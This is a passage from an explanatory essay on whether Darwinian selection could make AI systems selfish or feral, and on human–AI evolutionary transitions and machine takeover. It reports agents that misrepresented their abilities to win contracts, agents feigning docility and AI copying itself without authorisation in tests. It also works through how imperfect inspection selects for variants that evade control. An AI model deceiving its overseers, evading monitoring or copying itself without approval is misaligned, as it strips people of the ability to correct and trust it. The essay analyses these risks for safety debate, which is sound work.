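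Boudry and Friederich themselves emphasise that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But such dangers come from what the breeders want. One can say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate humans into copying them by making its ears floppy, but this adds nothing to the explanation that people find floppy ears cute.

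They argue that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and a bad record can ruin them. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Regulation and liability law helped make both industries safer.

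The airline comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Plane crashes harm the airline's own customers, whereas a company may profit when its AI sales agent misleads customers, who may never find out. Boudry and Friederich discuss other differences, such as AI's much wider range of uses and the difficulty of understanding how it works. On the second, they note that breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics, though they sometimes got harmful results they hadn't expected, such as poisonous potatoes.

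They also consider an agent that knows how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. They reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. This is a sound objection to explaining the selfishness by natural selection, but, as they acknowledge, an agent that became deceptive in some other way could be just as dangerous.

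### Two markets for arithmetic

Until recently, hardly any experiments had addressed this debate. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents sell answers to arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

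When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, and the model rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. The agents had no memory and no information about the payment rule or the risk of bankruptcy, so they could not plan around either.

In both markets, an average agent from the first round would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. In the accuracy market, it answered 37 per cent of problems correctly but needed 80 per cent to break even, so it lost about 215 units a round. In the token market, it wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with a neutral version in which they removed and copied agents at random.

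| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral version were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting prompts may by itself make agents more thorough. If so, selection in the token market overcame this tendency. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

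The token market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes because they did less of the working. Biologists call such traits correlated because selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

Both sides can use this result. Under Hendrycks's definition, the agents of the token market are selfish, because they multiplied by giving customers bad arithmetic, though nobody asked for that and no agent intended it. But agents under the other payment rule evolved in the opposite direction, as Boudry and Friederich would predict, and none became hungry for power. Real customers would also stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for qualities that customers can't easily check. Pilgrim and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ying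 and others, in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Tierra is a confined example of an ecosystem scenario.

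They also argued that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without being intelligent. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so systems that copy themselves efficiently would sooner or later divert some that people need. Such systems might also evolve quickly, because AI can pass on acquired improvements and deliberately change its own design.

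Boudry first answered in May 2026, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the trio's objections to the domestication argument and replies to each.

**Many selectors.** The trio objected that Boudry and Friederich largely assume that someone centrally controls copying and variation. But anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement, or an attacker for offensive ability. The trio thought this looked more like an ecosystem than the breeding of domestic animals.

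Boudry replied that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a common plan. Dogs evolved in many directions because different breeders wanted different things. For the same reason, having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. If some people breed AI systems to be addictive, they resemble cigarette companies, and the harm comes from the breeders' aims.

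Boudry is right that different preferences can cancel out, but preferences that breeders share will add up. Suppose half of all users prefer brief agents and half prefer chatty ones. On average, neither kind of agent has an advantage. But if both halves are slow to replace an agent that stores their records in an awkward format, such agents will spread in both groups, although nobody wanted them to. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. This describes the behaviour of many uncoordinated AI users better than either blind selection or a breeding programme does. Whether it is dangerous depends on which preferences the users share.

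The trio's main objection to the comparison with animals was that breeders chose traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which didn't affect whether people could control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and our advantage in cognitive ability is what lets us control them. Dogs are a counterexample to the claim about breeders, because breeders successfully selected them for obedience, which does affect control.

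Boudry's counterexample to the second part is the chess computer. After decades of improvement, chess computers play far better than any human, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it gives little evidence about agents that can write code and spend money. Whether selecting such agents for ability makes them harder to control depends on whether ability and resistance to control are correlated, as accuracy and token use were in the arithmetic markets. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that models have scored better on alignment tests over time and that competition gives companies an incentive to improve them. This suggests the correlation is negative, provided the tests do measure alignment.

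Widespread use of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria, and the trio expected control over AI reproduction to have a similar effect. They thought that unless this control is perfect, it will select most strongly for the ability to escape control.

Suppose inspectors catch 10 per cent of the lawbreaking agents in each round, so that their numbers relative to law-abiding agents are multiplied by 0.945. For a new variant that inspectors catch only 2 per cent of the time, the multiplier is 1.029, so it gains about 9 per cent a round on the other lawbreakers. If the inspectors improve and catch 20 per cent of ordinary lawbreakers, the variant gains more than 22 per cent a round on them. The trio are right that stricter control increases the relative advantage of evasion. But the variant grows no faster than before compared with law-abiding agents, and with fewer lawbreakers around, a new evasive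 variant has fewer chances to arise. Strict control can therefore still be worthwhile, especially if it begins early.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate for this reason. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But antivirus companies have mostly faced programs that don't evolve by themselves, so the comparison may be too optimistic.

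### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?* on his own site.

Müller and colleagues held that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. An agent that fails on average once in every 3,333 tasks still has a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If its copies perform a million tasks a day, they will fail about 300 of those tasks.

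Boudry granted that this was probably true and carried some risk, but pointed out that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour, without knowing anything about their genes. His answer shows that such breeding can work, but it does not address rare failures. These are a bigger problem for AI, because a company that misjudges a model may have released a million copies of it, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one bad dog.

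They disagreed more fundamentally about deception. The trio wrote that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives an AI system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry answered that language models only appear to deceive. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings are deceptive, but its genes spread if the markings fool birds. A language model in use is different, he argued, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

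That last claim seems too strong. If people keep using a model that flatters them or hides its mistakes, its developer has a reason to build the next release from it. This feedback is weaker than the moth's and passes through human decisions, but it is why Hendrycks listed merely seeming useful among the traits that could spread. Boudry's other argument is better. He noted in the earlier essay that laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive, so deception that people discover probably lowers a model's fitness. Retraining doesn't penalize deception that nobody discovers, so the disagreement again depends on how good the tests are.

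The April paper had described some research as edging closer to an ecosystem scenario, with the Darwin Gödel Machine as the most innovative example. Boudry objected that people still set its benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduce in the wild. Müller and colleagues conceded that evolution did not produce the self-copying seen in tests of AI systems, some of it unauthorised, but argued that this copying makes the transition to an ecosystem possible. Self-copying does remove one obstacle, but for evolution to follow, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough to copy themselves again.

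A smaller dispute concerned Covid-19. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have domesticated AI throughout its existence. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that scientists had known every conceivable route by which such a disease might arise, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry doubted this, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic. He expected feral AI to be just as hard to predict. If he is right, rules aimed at particular routes will miss some, which is a reason to restrict self-replication in general.

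Boudry replied to the precautionary principle by arguing that caution can also cause harm. He argued that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and that several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots even though Covid itself caused far more of them. He accepted that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

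Both sides therefore agree that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous and that governments should act to prevent it. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release. Animals and plants give this some support. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that many domesticated organisms have gone feral, even though domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild. But Boudry does not expect feral AI to end the world, and he sees no sign that current techniques are bringing it close.

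Their remedies also differ in scope. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the trio want absolute central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves would still allow ordinary publication of weights.

### Measuring the distance

Neither side had said how anyone would recognise the change from breeding to ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, took this up in PNAS on 10 July. They accepted the trio's distinction but thought regulators could not enforce it without measurable thresholds. They proposed asking whether an AI system, together with the tools and software around it, has five properties:

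- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some source of variation, such as rewriting its own instructions or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, the market or the difficulty of evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

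The first four are roughly Lewontin's conditions with copying made explicit, and the fifth concerns whether evolution could continue outside a laboratory. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of things such as prompts, memories and model merges, and to release nothing that can acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They give no numerical thresholds. An ordinary company agent with a memory and a browser might already have several of the properties, so a regulator would need to know how much of each to allow.

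Their lineage records could still help settle the dispute by showing who copied what and which variants lasted. The following observations would support one side or the other.

| What to observe | Would support Boudry | Would support Müller and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies that no person approved | They are rare and soon die out | They last for several generations |
| Attempts to remove such copies | The survivors are no harder to remove | Each attempt leaves survivors that are harder to remove |
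| More capable releases of a model | They are as easy to correct or shut down as earlier ones | They resist more, although developers select against it |
| Agents that serve very different users | They diverge, as dog breeds did | They converge on a trait that nobody wanted |
| Misconduct that developers train away | It also disappears in ordinary use | It disappears only in tests |

The first two observations would help show how near an ecosystem scenario is. Developers and security companies could look for such copies now, although finding none would be weak evidence about next year's models. The comparison between releases should give every model the same tasks and access to tools, because an agent that can rent computers has more ways to resist than one that can't.

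Whether many human selectors amount to blind selection is the easiest question to study by experiment. One could extend Pilgrim and colleagues' market by adding groups of customers who pay for different things, such as speed, accuracy or a pleasant manner, and letting any customer leave after noticing a mistake. If Boudry is right, the agents should become as different as their customers. Alternatively, because every group punishes the mistakes it notices, the agents might all become good at hiding them, in which case the customers would have bred deceptive agents without choosing to.

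## How new kinds of evolving individual arise

Population genetics, like every calculation so far, starts with things that can already reproduce, such as beetles or programs. It can show how an allele spreads through 1,000 beetles, but it assumes the beetles exist. The distant ancestors of a beetle's cells lived separately, and at some point collections of such cells began to reproduce and compete as wholes. A technological successor might also be a kind of individual that does not exist yet, so it matters whether evolutionary theory can explain how new kinds begin.

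Biologists normally explain complicated, useful traits, such as reproduction in a beetle, by natural selection. But selection among many-celled bodies can't explain how those bodies first came to reproduce, because it can't start until they do. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, criticizes biologists for tending to assume that the ability to reproduce somehow passes from the parts to the whole.

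### Two definitions of a major transition

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry turned this problem into a research programme with their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. (Szathmáry also co-wrote the 2026 warning about evolvable AI.) They described a major transition both as a change in how living things store and transmit information and as an event after which things that used to replicate independently can replicate only as parts of a larger whole.

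In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an article that shares the book's title, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues for keeping only the second description. He thinks the events it picks out are similar enough for one theory to cover them, whereas the first description is vague. The table applies his narrower definition to the book's eight transitions, as *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists them.

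| Before | After | Do separate units become parts of a new one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Simple cells (prokaryotes) | Complex cells (eukaryotes) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Many-celled organisms | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies | Yes |
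| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

Biologists call the "yes" cases transitions in individuality. Szathmáry has defended the broader list by arguing that a new individual often needs a new way of passing on information. A body with specialised parts, for example, needs cells that pass on their type, so that a liver cell produces more liver cells when it divides.

The two descriptions also suggest two ways machines might succeed humans. Machines could become a new carrier of inherited information and continue without us, much as DNA took over from RNA. Or people and machines could become parts of one larger individual, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell.

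### The merger of two microbes

Eukaryotic cells, which make up animals, plants and fungi, keep their DNA in a nucleus. The usual account of their origin has four steps:

1. An archaeon, a microbe from a different branch of life than bacteria, lived alongside a bacterium, and each probably used chemicals that the other released.
2. The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, and they grew dependent on each other. Many of the bacterium's genes moved to what was becoming the nucleus, as Ars Technica's *The first complex cells had genes from a complex mix of species* (2026) explains. The remnant of the bacterium is the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with chemical energy.
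3. They began to reproduce together. A mitochondrion can't reproduce outside a cell, and when the cell divides, both daughters receive mitochondria.
4. Selection acted on the whole. Cells in which the partners worked well together left more descendants, and both sets of genes spread.

Joint reproduction distinguishes a transition from ordinary cooperation. Bees and flowering plants depend on each other but reproduce separately. Joint reproduction does not, however, end all conflict between the partners. Rainey notes that if children inherited mitochondria from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the child and harm it. Inheriting them from only one parent prevents this.

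The real history was probably messier. Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* describes evidence that at least two other kinds of bacteria contributed genes, that giant viruses may have carried some of them, and that the process took hundreds of thousands of years. On this account, the mitochondrion arrived relatively late. One expert the centre consulted cautioned that bacteria swap genes so often that a gene's family tree may not show which microbe delivered it. Another noted that a second paper in *Nature* the same year had argued the opposite. So even in the best-studied merger of unrelated partners, biologists can't confidently identify all the partners or date each step.

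### How a group can begin to reproduce

Rainey avoids the circularity with ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups reproduce before they can do so on their own. He imagines a pond with little oxygen except at the surface. Single cells attach to reeds, and each cell grows into a floating mat around its reed. The mats eventually become too heavy and sink. A cell from another mat may then drift to the empty reed and start a new mat.

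Mats now die and leave offspring, though none has evolved a way of reproducing. Each new mat resembles its parent because it grows from one of the parent's cells. A mat whose cells grow slowly but hold together may leave more offspring than one whose cells grow quickly and make it sink. The spacing of the reeds therefore makes mats meet Lewontin's conditions.

Rainey reports that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the principle with bacteria. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and the other green, so that each well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each and used them to start 60 new communities. They chose the yellowest wells in one version of the experiment and chose at random in another. The green cells grew faster, and after 35 rounds of random choice they had taken over completely.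 When the researchers selected for yellow, both strains survived.

Selection on whole communities thus overcame selection on cells, but the researchers had to reproduce the communities with a pipette. For the community to become an individual in its own right, the bacteria would have to reproduce it themselves. In Rainey's hypothetical example of how that might start, only one in ten offspring communities looks like its parent, until a mutation makes red cells interact more closely with green ones and raises the figure to half. Communities with the mutation soon replace the others. In theoretical models, this kind of change can go far enough for inheritance to continue after the scaffold is removed. *Individuality Through Ecology* treats this shift from outside support to internal control as the main puzzle about new individuals, whereas earlier theorists had concentrated on how groups deal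 with members that exploit the rest.

Cooperation does not reliably lead to a transition. Okasha notes that single cells have evolved into many-celled organisms at least sixteen times, so that transition seems fairly easy. But most lineages of simple cells have never undergone any transition, and they are still the most abundant form of life. Partners can also remain partly cooperative indefinitely. Growing cooperation between people and machines is therefore weak evidence that they are becoming one individual.

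### Clay, nucleic acid and Moravec's machines

The idea of machines as a new hereditary line owes much to a theory that life began with crystals of clay. Alexander Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, had proposed the theory by 1971 and developed it in a 1982 book, *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life*. A crystal grows by adding material from the water around it. If the new layers repeat a flaw in the crystal's structure, each piece will carry the flaw when the crystal breaks. Some flaws might help a crystal grow faster or stay in a favourable place, and crystals with those flaws would spread.

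Organic molecules stick to clay, and some may have helped the crystals to grow. In Cairns-Smith's account, some organisms first made such molecules as aids and later came to have two sets of genes, one mineral and one organic. The organic genes were better at storing and using information, and they gradually took control of building the organism until the clay was unnecessary. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover.

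The theory has not won wide acceptance (Darling, *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham (1931–2016)*). In their 1995 book, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry accepted that clay crystals multiply, but found no convincing demonstration that crystals pass on their flaws, without which they have no heredity (passage reproduced in Tyler, *A. G. Cairns-Smith*). However, a takeover does not require clay. Many biologists think that RNA carried genetic information before DNA did. If so, DNA took over that role, but every cell still copies its genes into RNA to use them.

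In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to technology. He thought a second takeover had begun. People now depend on a huge store of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work each year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Richard Dawkins had already speculated in *The Blind Watchmaker* that a new takeover might be starting, led by computers.

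The takeover analogy shows that a helper can become independent without anyone intending it, but it is loose in other respects. Clay and nucleic acid are supposed to have competed for the same role in building one organism, whereas genes and culture mostly have different roles. A gene helps build a human body, for example, while a blueprint helps someone build a bridge. Machines could therefore take over every blueprint while human genes went on building human bodies as before. The analogy doesn't establish whether people would also lose the land, energy and other resources they live on, because that depends on competition.

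### What machines would need to reproduce alone

Moravec's condition, reproduction without help, is hard to meet. Software makes it look easier than it is because copying a file takes seconds, but the copying depends on a computer and on the industry that makes computers.

| What an independent machine lineage would need | Who or what provides it now |
| --- | --- |
| Copies of its own instructions | Ordinary computers, sometimes at the request of an AI system |
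| Chips | Specialised factories, which people build, supply and repair |
| Energy | Power stations and grids, which people maintain |
| Bodies and spare parts | Factories that still need human workers for many tasks |
| Raw materials | Mines, refineries and shipping, with a mixture of human and machine labour |
| The machines that make all these things | Other factories with the same needs |

Chips are probably the hardest part to make. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, has dominated the supply of these machines. ASML buys lenses, lasers and other parts from many specialised firms. A robot that could assemble another robot from ready-made components would still be far from reproducing, because it would need someone to supply the components. The self-reproducing machines that Eiben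 and colleagues reviewed had the same limitation.

Making almost everything is not enough. Suppose robots can build all their parts except one chip, human factories supply 100 of these chips a year, and each robot lasts five years. However fast the robots build bodies, their population can't stay above

100 × 5 = 500

and if the factories close, the last robot will stop working five years later. The missing chip controls the growth of the whole population, even if it weighs a gram.

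Still, machines could evolve without being independent, as HIV does. AI agents that copied themselves onto rented computers could evolve for as long as people kept the power on. A takeover would require much more, so evidence that AI systems can copy their files does not show that they could operate without people.

It is also unclear what would count as the reproducing individual. A bacterium contains all the machinery it needs to build another bacterium from simple chemicals, but the smallest collection of machines that could build all its own parts might be an entire industrial economy. If only one such economy existed, natural selection could not act on it as a whole, because it would have no rivals of its own kind. Selection could still act on the programs and robots inside it, but it might favour parts that harm the economy as they spread, as cancer cells harm a body.

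Cancer also shows that a body's own product can become a separate lineage. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cancers that spread from one animal to another in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These cancers began as an animal's own cells, escaped its control and have since evolved as independent populations, but they still need animals to live in. A feral AI that depended on human industry would be in a similar position. That is a reason for concern, but it falls well short of the takeover Moravec describes.

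### Humans and AI as one individual

In the 2023 paper, Rainey argued that a transition joining humans and AI devices could happen soon, with very little new technology and without machines that make their own chips. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and required parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would then inherit what their parents' devices had learned along with their parents' genes, so families would hand down combinations of person and device. If some combinations left more children than others, selection would act on the pair. The law would be a scaffold, like the reeds in the pond, and Rainey expected growing dependence to make it less necessary over time.

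Rainey raised an objection to his own argument. Parents can also pass on hammers, which affect their owners' lives and which people improve. He answered that AI, unlike a hammer, learns from a person and responds immediately, so dependence could develop much faster. This difference is real, but it concerns learning within one lifetime and does not make selection among families any faster.

Bownds (2025) reprints the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* under the same title. Rainey and Hochberg ask readers to imagine AI as a system spread throughout society that does not replicate but learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the early signs they point to include AI's influence on whom people meet as partners and what jobs and education they can get.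 In the future they describe, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle the information.

In his 2026 paper, Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage makes the new component itself instead of merging with an outsider. He distinguishes three ways AI might become such a component.

| Form of AI | What reproduces | State of things now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lasting system that does not replicate | Humans only | Current language models broadly fit |
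| A lineage that replicates by itself and becomes tied to humans | Humans and AI, at first separately | AI systems have copied themselves in tests |
| A system that children receive from their parents | The combination of human and AI | Only fragments, such as devices and accounts that parents hand down |

A lasting AI system could greatly change human evolution, for example by influencing who has children with whom, but by itself it would be part of the environment. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in connection with particular AI systems, so that human fitness depends on those systems. But he holds that a full new individual exists only once the combination of human and AI itself reproduces.

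The later paper is also more cautious. Rainey wrote in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that his new article sets out how to recognise a transition but does not predict one.

### Do children inherit the combination?

A human–AI pair, treated as a single unit, meets Lewontin's heredity condition if its offspring resemble it more than they resemble unrelated pairs in some trait that affects reproduction.

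Suppose half of all families use a cautious AI assistant and the other half use a bold one. Cautious families have 2.2 children on average, and bold families have 2. Then 2.2/4.2, or 52.4 per cent, of the children grow up in cautious families. Whether cautious assistants also become more common depends on where the children get their own assistants.

| Source of the children's assistants | Share of cautious pairs in the next generation |
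| --- | --- |
| All receive a copy of the family's | 52.4% |
| One in ten does, and the rest choose at random from an evenly split market | 50.2% |
| All get the same new release from one company | 0% or 100%, as the company decides |

Today's situation is closest to the last row. A company releases a model, and millions of people of all ages use copies with the same weights. The copies differ mainly in users' settings, saved memories and past conversations, which children do not usually inherit. Parents and children might use the same product through a family subscription, but they could both switch next month.

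Even with perfect inheritance, change would be slow. At the rates in the example, cautious pairs would make up about 72 per cent of the population after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. AI companies would have replaced the assistants many times by then. For a lasting combination to evolve, something would have to persist through those replacements, perhaps a growing family archive that each new model inherited.

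Only one of the four steps in the origin of the complex cell, partnership, is clearly present between people and AI. Dependence is lopsided, because no AI system could last long without people, while people could live without AI, though some would lose their jobs or struggle with their work. Joint reproduction is missing. A person may depend on a navigation app to find the way home, but having a child does not produce another copy of the app. Selection on the combined whole is also missing.

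Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, reaches a compatible conclusion from psychology. He ranks human–AI relations on five levels, from using a simple tool to sharing a system of thought in which person and AI maintain and revise memories together. He considers AI that helps people organise information to be common today, but he does not consider the highest level established. He points out that people and AI could become more closely integrated in their thinking without becoming a new unit of selection, so even the most intimate AI companion might not affect individuality in the biologist's sense.

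Companies may be a better place than families to look for a transition. Rainey's 2026 paper notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. AI could change this by storing a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a copyable form. In a chain of repair shops, for example, each shop's AI system might hire, train and supervise the staff. If a successful shop's system then opened new shops with new workers, and those shops resembled their parent more than others in the chain, the shops would form lineages.

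Copying would also raise the fidelity of inheritance, which was so low in firms that it was doubtful whether they formed Darwinian populations. A new shop would take months to produce rather than a human generation. Rainey expects such businesses to tend to select and keep workers who comply with the AI's routines. At first, though, a head office would probably choose which shops to copy, so humans would still control the breeding.

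If a transition did happen, humans would not necessarily be in charge. Rainey compares our possible position with that of the mitochondrion, which is essential to the cell but lost most of its genes to the nucleus. The fact that humans had made the AI would not affect selection on the combination of the two. If humans lost control in this way, it would count as technological succession even if their population grew. Hochberg is less alarmed, and says in the institute's announcement that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He notes that in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the resulting forms of organisation were more stable. That stability would be little comfort to people who valued their autonomy.

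### Extending the synthesis or using it

The beetle calculation assumed that a parent with one copy of each allele passes on either with equal probability. Population geneticists took this rule for granted until some asked why it holds and showed how selection could maintain it. Okasha (2018), in *The strategy of endogenization in evolutionary biology*, calls this endogenization, which means giving an evolutionary explanation of something earlier explanations assumed. He regards research on the origin of individuals as another example. This research adds to what the modern synthesis can explain, but mostly by applying selection to groups as well as to their members.

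The merger of two microbes looks harder to fit into the synthesis because it joined whole genomes, whereas under the synthesis change should come from slight genetic differences. Blackstone (2016), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes*, reports that people often call the merger "non-Darwinian" for this reason, but argues that a version of evolutionary theory with several levels of selection can accommodate it. That seems right for what followed the merger, since selection could gradually improve the partnership. But selection did not produce the meeting itself, and a general theory may never explain much about when such meetings occur.

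Rainey's proposals about AI use this enlarged theory. They add the idea that laws, devices and companies could provide a route of inheritance, and the extended synthesis already allows inheritance outside the genes. They still require that combinations vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so evidence about families or firms could show that the proposals do not apply.

Moravec's takeover is less closely connected to the theory. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book, Moravec expected culture to escape its "limiting Darwinian roots" once machines matched human minds, because the machines would design their own smarter descendants. Most of the change would then belong in the transmission term of the Price equation, and predicting it would require knowing what the designers wanted.

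## Whether competition ends in replacement or extinction

Moravec expected machines that could reproduce by themselves to make human DNA obsolete, but that would not necessarily mean human extinction. Bacteria reproduce thousands of times faster than oak trees, yet oaks are still abundant.

Among the beetles, the shares of *A* and *a* added up to 100 per cent, so one could spread only by replacing the other. But a group's share can fall without its numbers falling. If a town of 1,000 people acquires 9,000 robots, the human share of the population falls to 10 per cent even though nobody has died. Whether the number of people falls too depends on how the robots affect the resources people live on. Fitness is a rate of leaving descendants and does not measure that effect.

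### The competition equations

Ecologists usually start with two equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Each species, if alone, grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the number its surroundings can support. A competitor uses up part of that capacity. For voles (*V*) and mice (*M*) in one meadow, the equations are

d*V*/d*t* = *r*<sub>V</sub> *V* (1 − (*V* + *aM*) / *K*<sub>V</sub>)

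d*M*/d*t* = *r*<sub>M</sub> *M* (1 − (*M* + *bV*) / *K*<sub>M</sub>)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the numbers of mice and voles change. *K* is the carrying capacity, and *r* is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. The competition effect *a* is the effect of one mouse on the voles, measured in voles. If *a* is 0.05, twenty mice use up as much of what voles need as one extra vole would. Likewise, *b* is the effect of one vole on the mice, measured in mice.

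Suppose the meadow could support 100 voles or 1,000 mice, that *a* is 0.05 and that *b* is 0.5. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Growth stops when both brackets equal zero, which means that

*V* = 100 − 0.05*M* and *M* = 1,000 − 0.5*V*

Substituting the second expression into the first gives *V* = 50 + 0.025*V*, so *V* = 50/0.975, or about 51, and *M* is about 974. The mice reduce the vole population by about half, but both species persist. A few voles in a meadow full of mice could multiply, because 1,000 mice take up 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 of the voles' 100 places.

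| | Voles | Mice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 51 | 974 |
| Effect of each mouse on voles rises to 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Capacity for mice rises to 1,500 | 26 | 1,487 |
| Capacity for mice rises to 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |

If each mouse has an effect of 0.2, then 1,000 mice take up 200 vole places, twice as many as there are, so the voles die out. They also die out if each mouse's effect stays at 0.05 but the meadow comes to support more than 2,000 mice, since 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. A competitor can therefore eliminate another species by becoming more numerous, without becoming more aggressive.

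The growth rates do not affect the final population sizes. If the mice bred a hundred times faster, they would reach 974 sooner, but there would still be 51 voles. So we cannot infer whether software will displace people from how quickly it copies itself, even if it does so in seconds.

Sometimes the species that was there first wins. Suppose each mouse reduces the number of voles a meadow can support by 0.2, and each vole reduces the number of mice by 15. A meadow with 100 voles then has no room for mice, and one with 1,000 mice has no room for voles. *Phase Plane Analysis on Time Scales for a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (2026) gives the general condition for a balance point with both species present: either each species can grow when rare, or neither can. If neither can, the balance is unstable, and a small disturbance lets one species or the other take over the meadow. An established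 population can therefore keep out a competitor that would have beaten it from an equal start.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) separates two influences on the outcome of competition. A niche difference is anything that makes members of a species limit each other more than they limit the other species, such as eating different food. A fitness difference is one species' overall competitive advantage. Fitness here compares species, whereas in the beetle example it compared variants within one population. Niche differences let a species recover when it becomes rare, because it then escapes most of the competition from its own kind. A smaller fitness difference also helps, but without a niche difference it can only slow the losing species' decline.

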